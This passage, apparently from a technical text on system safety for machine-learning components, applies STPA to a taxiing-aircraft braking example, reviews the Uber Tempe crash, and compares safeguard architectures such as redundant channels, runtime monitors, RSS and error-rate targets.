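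In the fourth step, the analysts might explain the missing brake command with the following loss scenario. An aircraft taxis towards a restricted area on a clear evening, with the sun low behind the No Entry sign. The camera works, but the network detects the sign in only a few of the twelve images, too few for the confirmation step. The controller wrongly treats the lack of a detection as evidence that the way is clear, so it does not brake. The crew, dazzled by the same sun, does not brake either.

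Engineers could address this scenario by training the network on more images with low sun, or by stopping the controller from treating missing feedback as proof that the taxiway is clear. Leveson and Thomas warn about controllers that assume a default value when feedback does not arrive. An engineer who examined only the network would probably propose just the extra training.

The brakes could be released too soon even if the detector made no mistake. As the aircraft nears the sign, the sign leaves the camera's view. The detector correctly reports that the image contains no sign, but the controller treats the danger as over and releases the brakes, and the aircraft rolls on. A more accurate network would not prevent this. The handbook has a similar scenario in which the wheel speed briefly reads zero during anti-skid braking, and the brake controller treats the aircraft as stopped.

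Finally, the analysts consider correct commands that have no effect. A braking command may not slow the aircraft if hydraulic pressure is low, the taxiway is too wet for the tyres to grip, or another controller has switched the brakes to a different mode.

### Where the learned component sits in the loop

A learned component can serve as a sensor, maintain the controller's process model, or act as the controller. The questions in the table adapt Leveson and Thomas's general lists of causes to each role.

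| Position | Example | Questions about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A network that detects signs | In what conditions is its output wrong, late or missing? Does it measure what the controller needs to know? |
| Process model | A model that predicts where a nearby vehicle will go | Can it misinterpret correct feedback? What does it assume when feedback is missing or contradictory? What does it forget? |
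| Controller | A network that decides when and how hard to brake | In which situations does it choose the wrong command? What did training reward? Can its choices become unsuitable as conditions change? |

A learned sensor is the easiest of these to check, because engineers can compare its output with the real scene. But an accurate sensor can still measure the wrong thing, as the sign detector does when a sign has blown down.

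Errors in a process model develop over time. A model may interpret each image correctly but still lose track of an object between images, and testing it on separate images would not reveal this.

A learned controller's beliefs may be impossible to separate from its decisions, because both can depend on the same parameters. The right answer also has no simple label, since the best braking command depends on what happens next.

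A component's position in the control structure depends on its authority as well as its technology. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of possible sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in premature babies. The warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it becomes a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, because the model then partly controls the doctors. A learned model can also be what is controlled, such as an image generator that people steer with prompts and filters.

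### Treating developers as controllers

A control structure usually describes a system in operation, which leaves out the people who chose a learned component's data and training method. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Only two of the papers modelled the development process as well as operation, and none examined the internals of the learned component.

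DeepSTPA extends STPA with two sets of control loops. One set covers development, from preparing the data to training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. The other covers the layers inside the neural network. Analysts can use these loops to trace a wrong output in operation back to a design decision or forward through the network's calculations.

Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an automatic emergency brake for cars. The brake's controller had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives numerical rewards for good results. An ordinary STPA would identify the unsafe control action "the component does not provide the correct signal". DeepSTPA added several possible origins, including:

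- a developer designs a reward that omits one of the system's goals;
- a developer chooses unsuitable training settings;
- a layer of the network discards too much detail from its input;
- the network's estimate of the future reward for an action differs from the true value.

The extra loops for developers are useful because an incomplete reward results from a developer's decision, which someone can review. The loops inside the network are less convincing. Leveson and Thomas require every unsafe control action to have a context, but "the layer discards too much detail" includes no context that an analyst could use to write a safety constraint. The resulting requirements, such as more varied training data and a better balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones, are standard advice for training almost any such network.

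Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and complex. These ratings are their own qualitative judgement. They did not have independent teams use both methods on the same system.

Rismani and colleagues also included developers but did not analyse the layers of the network. They applied STPA to the sepsis warning, a learned controller for insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each case they chose three system boundaries, covering parts of development and use, and drew nine control diagrams in all. They found that the steps of STPA needed few changes, and they used their experience to write a guideline called PHASE.

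The unsafe control actions in these cases fell into three groups. The most common were malfunctions, such as a pump that fails to release enough insulin. Others were poor design decisions or misuse. For example, the team preparing data for the sepsis model could include clinical variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, although the model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect it. The rest were failures of communication, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements. A recurring cause was a missing feedback loop between the people who created a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

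Rismani and colleagues also counted losses of privacy, comfort and creative diversity, which a conventional safety analysis would leave out. Their cases show that STPA can describe very different learned systems, including ones that cannot physically injure anyone. The researchers did not compare STPA with other methods, so it is unclear from their work whether it finds more problems. They also warn that control and feedback are a poor way to describe the relationships between people who make decisions together.

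### Designing controls with a language model's help

Many software products have few controls to analyse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) therefore proposes using STPA to design new controls as well as to examine existing ones, with a language model doing much of the listing. Its example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, had almost no safeguards beyond its written instructions and those built into ChatGPT.

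The researchers used GPT-4o to suggest stakeholders, the losses each could suffer, and the hazards behind each loss. This produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and generating the hazards cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of these, such as the hazard that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

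For each hazard, the researchers prompted the model for controls that would prevent it, make it less likely, make it less likely to lead to a loss, or reduce the damage. The model generated 10 to 15 designs per hazard. The researchers chose three hazards, selected and combined designs for them, drew the new control structure, and looked for unsafe control actions in it. Their first design included a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but nothing ensured that anyone would look at it or keep paying attention after many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a monthly check-in with the person responsible.

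The second round of analysis is the best part of the proposal because it treats each new safeguard as a possible source of trouble. The long lists are weaker evidence. For example, one of the 50 hazards is the lack of a central dashboard, which Leveson and Thomas would reject because it is a missing component rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they want developers to judge which suggestions matter. They also expect that developers without safety training may do a superficial analysis, and that some will rely too much on the model.

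### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. STPA is meant to anticipate accidents like this one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and inspectors found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

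The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
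| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The NTSB did not use STPA, but its findings can be restated in STPA's terms. The main unsafe control action is that the driving system does not brake while a person is crossing the car's path. Several interactions led to it.

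Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record that the woman was steadily crossing the road, although the sensors detected her throughout. The designers also had not planned for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The controller's process model was wrong because of how the software combined classification with prediction.

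When the system finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back the brakes for one second, as designed, and gave the operator no alert during the delay. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In STPA's terms, the delay was a safeguard against braking at the wrong time, but it made the car more likely to brake too late.

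Even without the delay, the system would not have had time to reach full braking. Its automatic braking was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds and had 1.2. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was not designed to brake hard to reduce the severity. Instead, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

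The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between their commands. Switching off Volvo's system avoided these conflicts but removed a layer of protection. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others.

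The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, so supervisors got little feedback about whether operators were watching the road.

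The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators were among the contributing causes. The operator breaking the rules and the classifier labeling a pedestrian as a vehicle were both failures of a kind, but nothing had broken, and several of the most dangerous features were deliberate design choices.

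Before Uber resumed testing, it changed those choices as well as the software's ability to recognise pedestrians. The new software keeps an object's history when the object's class changes, and it brakes without the delay. Volvo's system stays on, and a second person rides in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

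STPA's rule about context would have been useful here. An analyst who wrote "while a person is crossing the car's path" would have had to ask what the system could mistake that person for that would keep the car from braking, and "an unknown, stationary object" is an obvious candidate. That question is easier to identify after the accident, though. Uber also already knew about the conflict between the two braking systems, so a better list of hazards would not have been enough without a safer decision about how to handle that conflict.

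### Objections and replies

One objection to STPA is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect what they find, and call for industry standards for a good analysis. In the braking illustration, an analyst who had thought only about restricted areas would have left out H2 and missed the danger of stopping on a runway. Leveson and Thomas reply that later steps can catch some mistakes. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, for example, they won't examine it in the third step, but they should find the same problem in the fourth, when they consider missing or late feedback. Leveson and Thomas also have analysts link every scenario to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss. These links help reviewers find errors in the reasoning, but they can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed.

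Researchers disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas say it has taken much less time and money than traditional hazard analysis, while Hong and colleagues consider it too slow for most software teams. Both may be right, because Leveson and Thomas compare STPA with other formal methods, whereas most software teams do no hazard analysis. Analysts can limit the work by starting with a simple diagram and adding detail only where it matters, though extensions such as DeepSTPA add to it.

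A third complaint is that STPA gives no probabilities. Engineers can use it to identify a missed sign as dangerous, but not to work out how many signs the detector may miss while meeting an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Leveson and Thomas consider this an advantage. They argue that nobody can know the probability of a hazard before the design is detailed, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They also argue that engineers on real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even when those hazards had plausible causes.

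This is a good reason not to remove hazards from the list based on guesses, but a weaker reason to avoid using numbers for a learned component. Engineers can measure how often a fixed network is wrong on a representative sample of inputs. STPA can help identify which errors to count and in which conditions, but engineers need another method to set the acceptable rate.

There is also no proof that an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete" because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The proof doesn't cover the analysts' choice of losses, hazards, controllers or contexts. Leveson and Thomas also report that in comparisons with older methods, including FMEA and fault trees, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more. This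 is evidence that the method is thorough, but it doesn't prove that no scenarios remain. They therefore advise analysts to return to earlier steps as they learn more, and to add a hazard whenever an important unsafe control action doesn't fit any hazard on the list.

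## Choosing an architecture that limits the harm from learned errors

Once analysts have listed the hazards and unsafe control actions, designers can decide which functions a learned component will perform and what will keep its errors from causing an accident. They can do this before anyone trains a model, and a good choice can make the model's accuracy much less critical.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC describe the main choices in a technical report known as TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI:

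- inside a safety function, such as the sign detector in a system that warns the crew;
- in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, such as a robot arm with a learned controller and an ordinary switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate;
- as a tool for developing safety functions, such as a language model that suggests hazards to analysts.

Equipment that uses AI is usually easiest to justify as safe when it has conventional protection, because the argument depends mainly on that protection. When AI is inside the safety function, its errors can defeat the protection directly. Errors from an AI development tool reach the system only through the design, so engineers have a chance to find them first.

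*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of TR 5469, includes a scale for how much depends on the AI. Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system, and level B covers AI used only during development. Level C covers AI that affects the safety function indirectly, including AI that gives extra protection on which nobody relies. Level D covers AI that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it cannot affect the safety function. Some deep networks satisfy neither the existing standards nor any known supplement to them, and TR 5469 offers adequate methods for these networks only at level D.

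A component's level depends on the architecture around it. The sign detector is at level A if the crew's warning depends on it. It would probably be at level C if a conventional system gave every required warning and the detector only added some earlier warnings.

Designers have six main options, which they can combine:

| Option | Example in the braking system | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
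| No learned component | Compare the aircraft's position with an airport map | A conventional method that does the job well enough |
| A second, different channel | Use both the map and the camera | Channels that rarely fail for the same reason |
| A runtime monitor with a simple fallback | Brake when the aircraft is about to lose the ability to stop in time | Trustworthy information and a safe fallback |
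| A limit on permitted actions | Cap the braking force that the system can command | A limit that prevents harm without making the system useless |
| A human check | Alert the crew and let them decide whether to brake | A person with enough time, information and attention |
| A narrower operating domain | Use the system only at low speed or at certain airports | A reliable way to tell when the aircraft is outside the domain |

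### Avoiding or shrinking the learned task

Designers who can do without a learned component avoid the problem of a missing specification. For example, engineers can use ordinary methods to specify and test a check that compares an aircraft's position with a boundary on a map. A map also covers areas whose signs have blown down, but it would not show a temporary closure that nobody had entered. An error of several metres in the aircraft's measured position could also make the warning late.

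Changing a system's surroundings can also make a difficult function less important. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, long before modern neural networks. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* explains that driverless trains usually run on separate, fenced-off track, and that platform doors keep passengers from falling onto it. A vision model for detecting people on the line could add protection, but far fewer people would depend on it than on a similar model used on an open street.

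A narrower operating domain makes the learned task easier but does not remove it. At 30 knots, the sign detector must recognise a sign in little more than a second for the pilot to stop in time. At 15 knots, by the same calculation, the aircraft travels 23 metres while the pilot reacts and 5 metres while it brakes. This leaves 57 of the original 85 metres, or more than seven seconds, for the detector to recognise the sign. This lower speed limit would therefore give the detector about six times as long, with no change to the network.

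A speed limit is also easier to enforce than a rule such as "use only when the signs are clean and the air is clear", because the system can measure its speed without interpreting an image.

### Two channels and their shared failures

A second channel is another way of performing the same function, so that one can succeed when the other fails. Suppose that two channels each miss 1 demand in 100, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act, such as an aircraft approaching a No Entry sign. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss is:

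0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as low sun that blinds two cameras, and that the rest are independent. The probability becomes:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

The pair's joint miss rate is about eleven times the figure from simple multiplication, and more than nine-tenths of the joint misses come from the common cause. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the joint miss rate would still be about 1.0 × 10⁻³. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the pair's rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

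Small tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. In 1,000 demands, each channel would miss about ten, and both would miss the same demand only about once, even with the common cause. Engineers could easily see no joint misses and conclude that the channels were independent.

A second copy of the same network adds no protection against learned errors. Training a new network on the same data helps less than it might seem to, because such models tend to rely on the same misleading patterns, as *Planning for Mistakes* notes. For the same reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that redundant systems with learned parts need different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. TR 5469 suggests further differences, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and hardware.

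TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can only cover causes that someone has put into the simulator. If nobody has simulated a dirty windscreen, the results don't show whether dirt makes both networks fail.

For the braking system, a camera and a map make a better pair than two cameras, because low sun doesn't affect the map. But both would send their warnings through the same controller and flight warning system. A failure there would block both warnings, so the calculation above applies only to the part that designers have duplicated.

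The designers must also decide what to do when the channels disagree. If either channel can trigger the alert, the system misses a sign only when both channels miss it, but it produces every false alert from both. If both must agree, false alerts become rarer, but the system misses about 2 signs in 100, twice as many as either channel alone. A second channel can therefore make a system less safe if the designers combine the two in the wrong way.

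### Handing over in time

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce a design that works equally well when the main controller is a neural network.

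In runtime assurance, a primary controller normally runs the system and does not need to be fully verified. A separate runtime monitor checks the system during operation and triggers a safe response when necessary. In one version, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified.

The monitor must hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system safe, rather than waiting until the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

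They therefore distinguish the allowed states, A, from a smaller set of safe states, S:

S = {x : φ(t, x) is in A for all t ≥ 0}

Here x is the current state, and φ(t, x) is the state after the fallback has been in control for t seconds. A state is safe only if the fallback, starting from there, would always keep the system within the allowed states.

For an aircraft approaching a restricted area at speed v and distance d, the allowed states are those with d greater than zero. If the fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft stays out of the area only if v²/12 is less than d. At 30 knots, this gives the 20-metre limit from the STPA illustration. The handover has to come a little earlier because the brakes take time to respond. If they took half a second, the aircraft would travel nearly 8 metres in that time, and the monitor would have to act about 28 metres from the boundary.

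Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the monitor repeatedly simulate the fallback during operation. Calculating them in advance reduces the onboard computer's work but becomes impractical for complex systems. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Auto GCAS simulates the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre if that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain.

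Because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, it does not get harder to make as the primary controller becomes more complex. Developers can also retrain the primary controller without repeating the verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach particularly where nobody can fully verify a realistic system with learned parts. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

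### How much freedom the fallback allows

A weak fallback forces the monitor to intervene early. If engineers could guarantee only 3 metres per second squared of braking, perhaps because the taxiway might be wet, the braking distance at 30 knots would double to 40 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. The system it describes has several fallback controllers and works out which states are safe in the current conditions, so it doesn't always have to assume the worst. In tests, it kept a robot safe despite injected faults and protected it from errors by a controller trained to imitate examples.

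Designers also need a rule for when the fallback should return control to the learned controller. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out that the fallback in the traditional scheme keeps control permanently. Their design instead returns control to the neural controller and retrains it during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. This preserves more of the benefit of learning, but the retrained controller is not the one developers tested, so safety depends even more on the monitor.

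If the system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, it may switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with simple switches and say that filters which make the smallest necessary change to each command avoid it, but Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of safety filters. A designer should therefore test for it with both switches and filters. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

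The fallback doesn't always need full verification in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. They proved the architecture safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. These checks let designers use a more capable fallback, but the proof still requires an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

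### Limiting what the model may do

Designers can restrict a learned controller's commands instead of switching to another controller. A fixed cap on steering force or braking is simple to verify. However, TR 5469 warns that a tight limit can make the learned controller behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller. A fixed limit also works poorly for moving vehicles because the same command can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another.

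Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that adjusts the limits on a learned planner to the traffic situation. The planner is unrestricted while the situation is safe, but once the situation becomes dangerous, the car must respond in a prescribed way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

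For a car following another, the rule considers the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as the rule assumes possible. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The smallest safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

The rear and front cars travel at speeds v_r and v_f. The response time is ρ, and the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time is a. The rear car's minimum braking is b_r, and the front car's maximum braking is b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

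Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the rear and front braking rates are 4 and 8. The four terms are then:

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must stop accelerating by the end of its response time and brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule will not hit the one in front if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that, within the model, cars following RSS along a lane do not collide.

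The safe distance depends heavily on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 65 metres, and the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the assumed values, which involves deciding which emergencies the car may ignore.

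RSS also aims to stop a car from causing accidents, not to keep it out of every accident. If the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the following car may be unable to avoid a crash even though it has obeyed the rule. Analysts who treat any death as a loss would still have to count any death in such a crash.

The calculation relies on distances and speeds that the car has to perceive. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second but the perception system reports 20, the true safe distance is about 51 metres, and a gap of 40 metres is 11 metres too short. The formula would give the wrong answer even if the program had no errors. The rules for pedestrians use different values, so the car must also identify what is ahead, which Uber's system failed to do in Tempe.

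Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately and propose using at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect any object. They say engineers could then support a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour with about 100,000 hours of data, whereas testing the whole system directly would take about a billion. A saving this large depends on the subsystems failing almost independently, and the two-channel calculation shows that even a modest common cause of failure could undo most of it.

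### What a human check can catch

A person is a useful check when they have time to act and independent information to act on. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a driverless train that calls a remote operator if an obstacle ahead has not moved after twenty seconds. The train does not need an immediate answer, and the operator can look at the camera images. The operator in Tempe had only seconds to notice the problem and intervene, and nothing prompted them to do so.

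People can also catch false detections more easily than missed ones. If the braking system gives a false alert, the pilots can look for the sign and see that there isn't one. If the system misses a sign, it gives no alert, so the pilots have no prompt to look. Frequent false alerts make human checking less reliable, because people who receive too many start to dismiss them without looking.

Designers can ask less of people by making actions reversible. An email program that suggests a reply lets the user edit or delete it, so most errors do little harm. This is seldom possible for a moving vehicle, where the most serious consequences are permanent.

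### Monitors that have to perceive

All these safeguards need information about the world, and a monitor that uses learned perception to get it can make the same mistakes as the component it checks. This is the main weakness of runtime monitoring for learned components. Auto GCAS largely avoids it because it uses navigation data and a stored terrain map, and does not have to recognise anything in an image. A monitor for the sign detector would have to detect signs itself, which is the task that the designers could not specify.

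A common response is to check whether the system is still in its operational design domain, rather than whether each answer is right. But the National Academies point out that a domain detector may itself depend on machine learning, for instance to recognise fog, so its errors can also threaten safety. If the haze that hides a sign also makes the image look like an ordinary overcast day, the detector and the monitor will fail together.

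Novelty detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data, can also fail, because a network learns to represent only the features that help with its training task. If a new kind of object differs in some other feature, the network represents it much like a familiar object, and the detector misses it. Engineers can test the detector on held-out unusual examples, but they can't check before deployment whether future surprises will resemble those examples.

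*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for judging a monitor:

- safety gain, the improvement in safety that comes from adding the monitor;
- residual hazard, the danger that remains compared with a perfect model;
- availability cost, the loss of useful operation.

The safety gain can be negative, since a monitor that rejects correct answers at the wrong moments may make the system more dangerous.

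*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports tests of three kinds of monitor on a camera-based system for landing aircraft. The first checked for departures from the operational design domain, the second for images unlike the training data, and the third for images the particular model could not handle. Together they correctly rejected only about half of the sources of error and reduced availability by about 0.3.

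The monitor for unfamiliar images worked well on corrupted images, but it also rejected images that the model could have processed correctly. The monitor based on the model's own limits was less effective on corrupted images. On ordinary test images, however, it improved safety about as much as the other monitors and reduced availability much less. The better choice therefore depends on the conditions that the aircraft will meet. Either monitor would still miss a substantial share of the errors.

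A monitor is more independent if it uses a different sensor and checks something other than the learned output. *Planning for Mistakes* describes two such monitors on trains, neither of which has to interpret images. In one example, a vision model controls a door, and a pressure sensor can override it if someone is in the way. In the other, a learned model sets the train's speed, and a separate controller applies the brakes when a gyroscope detects that the train is leaning too far in a curve.

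Some domain checks can also avoid relying on perception. The braking system could calculate the sun's position from the time, place and heading, and warn the crew when low sun is likely to dazzle the camera. This would cover one known weakness without using the dazzled camera's images, but it wouldn't detect dirt on a sign.

A map can also serve as a check, but it may protect against only one type of error. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a GPS guard that reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80 per cent. A guard that only rejects detections cannot restore a traffic light that the detector missed. Missed signs are the greater concern for the braking system, so the map would have to raise alerts by itself.

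### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that intervenes too often can lose its value because people switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false manoeuvre. Its developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would seem justified. The developers concluded from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground. Intervening earlier would leave a larger margin each time, but pilots might then switch the system off and have no protection at all.

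False alarms are a particular problem when the danger is rare. Suppose a domain detector catches 99 per cent of trips that leave the domain and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. If one trip in a thousand leaves the domain, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Making the detector more sensitive would catch a few more real departures but would usually add many more false alarms.

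The right balance depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention would do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because a delay does little harm. The braking system may need a different balance for each of its outputs. An unnecessary alert on a taxiway is a nuisance, but unnecessary braking on an active runway could cause a collision.

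### When the fallback causes harm

A fallback is safe only in some circumstances, so it needs its own hazard analysis. At the English chemical reactor, the computer's fallback was to freeze the controls, which led to the accident. Cutting the power may be safe for a factory machine but not for an aircraft in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, could fly in a safe circle instead.

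Even a well-tested manoeuvre needs restrictions. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It must also stay inactive if a system it depends on has failed, because a navigation fault could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

Less drastic fallbacks can sometimes give the system more time. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach it cautiously, since it may be able to identify the object from closer up. The aircraft could also slow down when the camera's view is poor, provided that this does not endanger traffic close behind it.

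If the braking system's monitor rejects the camera's images, the system should tell the pilots that sign detection is unavailable. Otherwise, they may take the lack of an alert to mean that the way is clear. The warning turns a possible malfunction into a known loss of function, so the pilots can look for signs more carefully. That change would not be enough for Paul and colleagues' runway system, where loss of steering is also catastrophic, unless something else could steer the aircraft.

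## Deriving error-rate targets for the learned component

A good architecture limits the harm from a missed sign, but designers still have to decide how many misses to accept. Pai calculates this for the simplest form of the braking system, a single chain of parts with no second channel. Pai starts from the safety objective for the alert, assigns part of it to the learned component, converts that part into a miss rate per image, and works out how many images are needed to test the network.

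### Dividing up the safety objective

The alert may malfunction with a probability of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai draws a fault tree with this malfunction at the top and three kinds of cause below it:

- the flight warning system malfunctions when it should present the alert;
- the braking controller malfunctions, which includes acting on a wrong answer from the learned component;
- some other hardware fails at random.

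Any one of these is enough to spoil the alert, so their small probabilities roughly add up, and the total must stay within the objective. The sum leaves out programming errors in the controller and the warning system, because aviation handles those through development assurance levels. Pai does include the learned component's wrong answers. This departs from the recommended practice, in which the lowest events of such a tree are hardware failures, but without those wrong answers the tree would have no place for a missed sign.

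Pai keeps the figures of Dmitriev and colleagues, who assumed that an average flight lasts four hours, which makes the whole objective 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. They allotted a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs. They also assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, and halving the allocation gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this figure per flight or per taxi operation, but it is easiest to understand as a limit for each sign, with the learned component allowed to miss no more than one in 5,000.

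The designers could have given the learned component more of the budget and the hardware less, since the tree's logic does not require the figure of one tenth. Pai notes that a different split would change the requirements but not the method.

### Why the window holds twelve images

The confirmation step considers twelve images at a time. That number depends on how long the system has to recognise a sign and how many images the network processes per second. At the top taxi speed of 15.43 metres per second, the pilot's reaction and the braking use up all but about 19 of the 85 metres from which the system must detect a sign. The time available is therefore:

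(85 − 46.3 − 19.8) / 15.43 ≈ 1.2 seconds

Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is about ten per second. The system must raise the alert by the time the aircraft has covered these 19 metres.

### How many images may the network miss?

The confirmation step counts the images in which the network has detected a sign and confirms the sign if there are at least six, in any order. The component therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. Pai treats each image as a separate trial with the same probability p of a miss, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

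Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. If the network misses a tenth of the images, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the total to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. The component just meets the objective when p is 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

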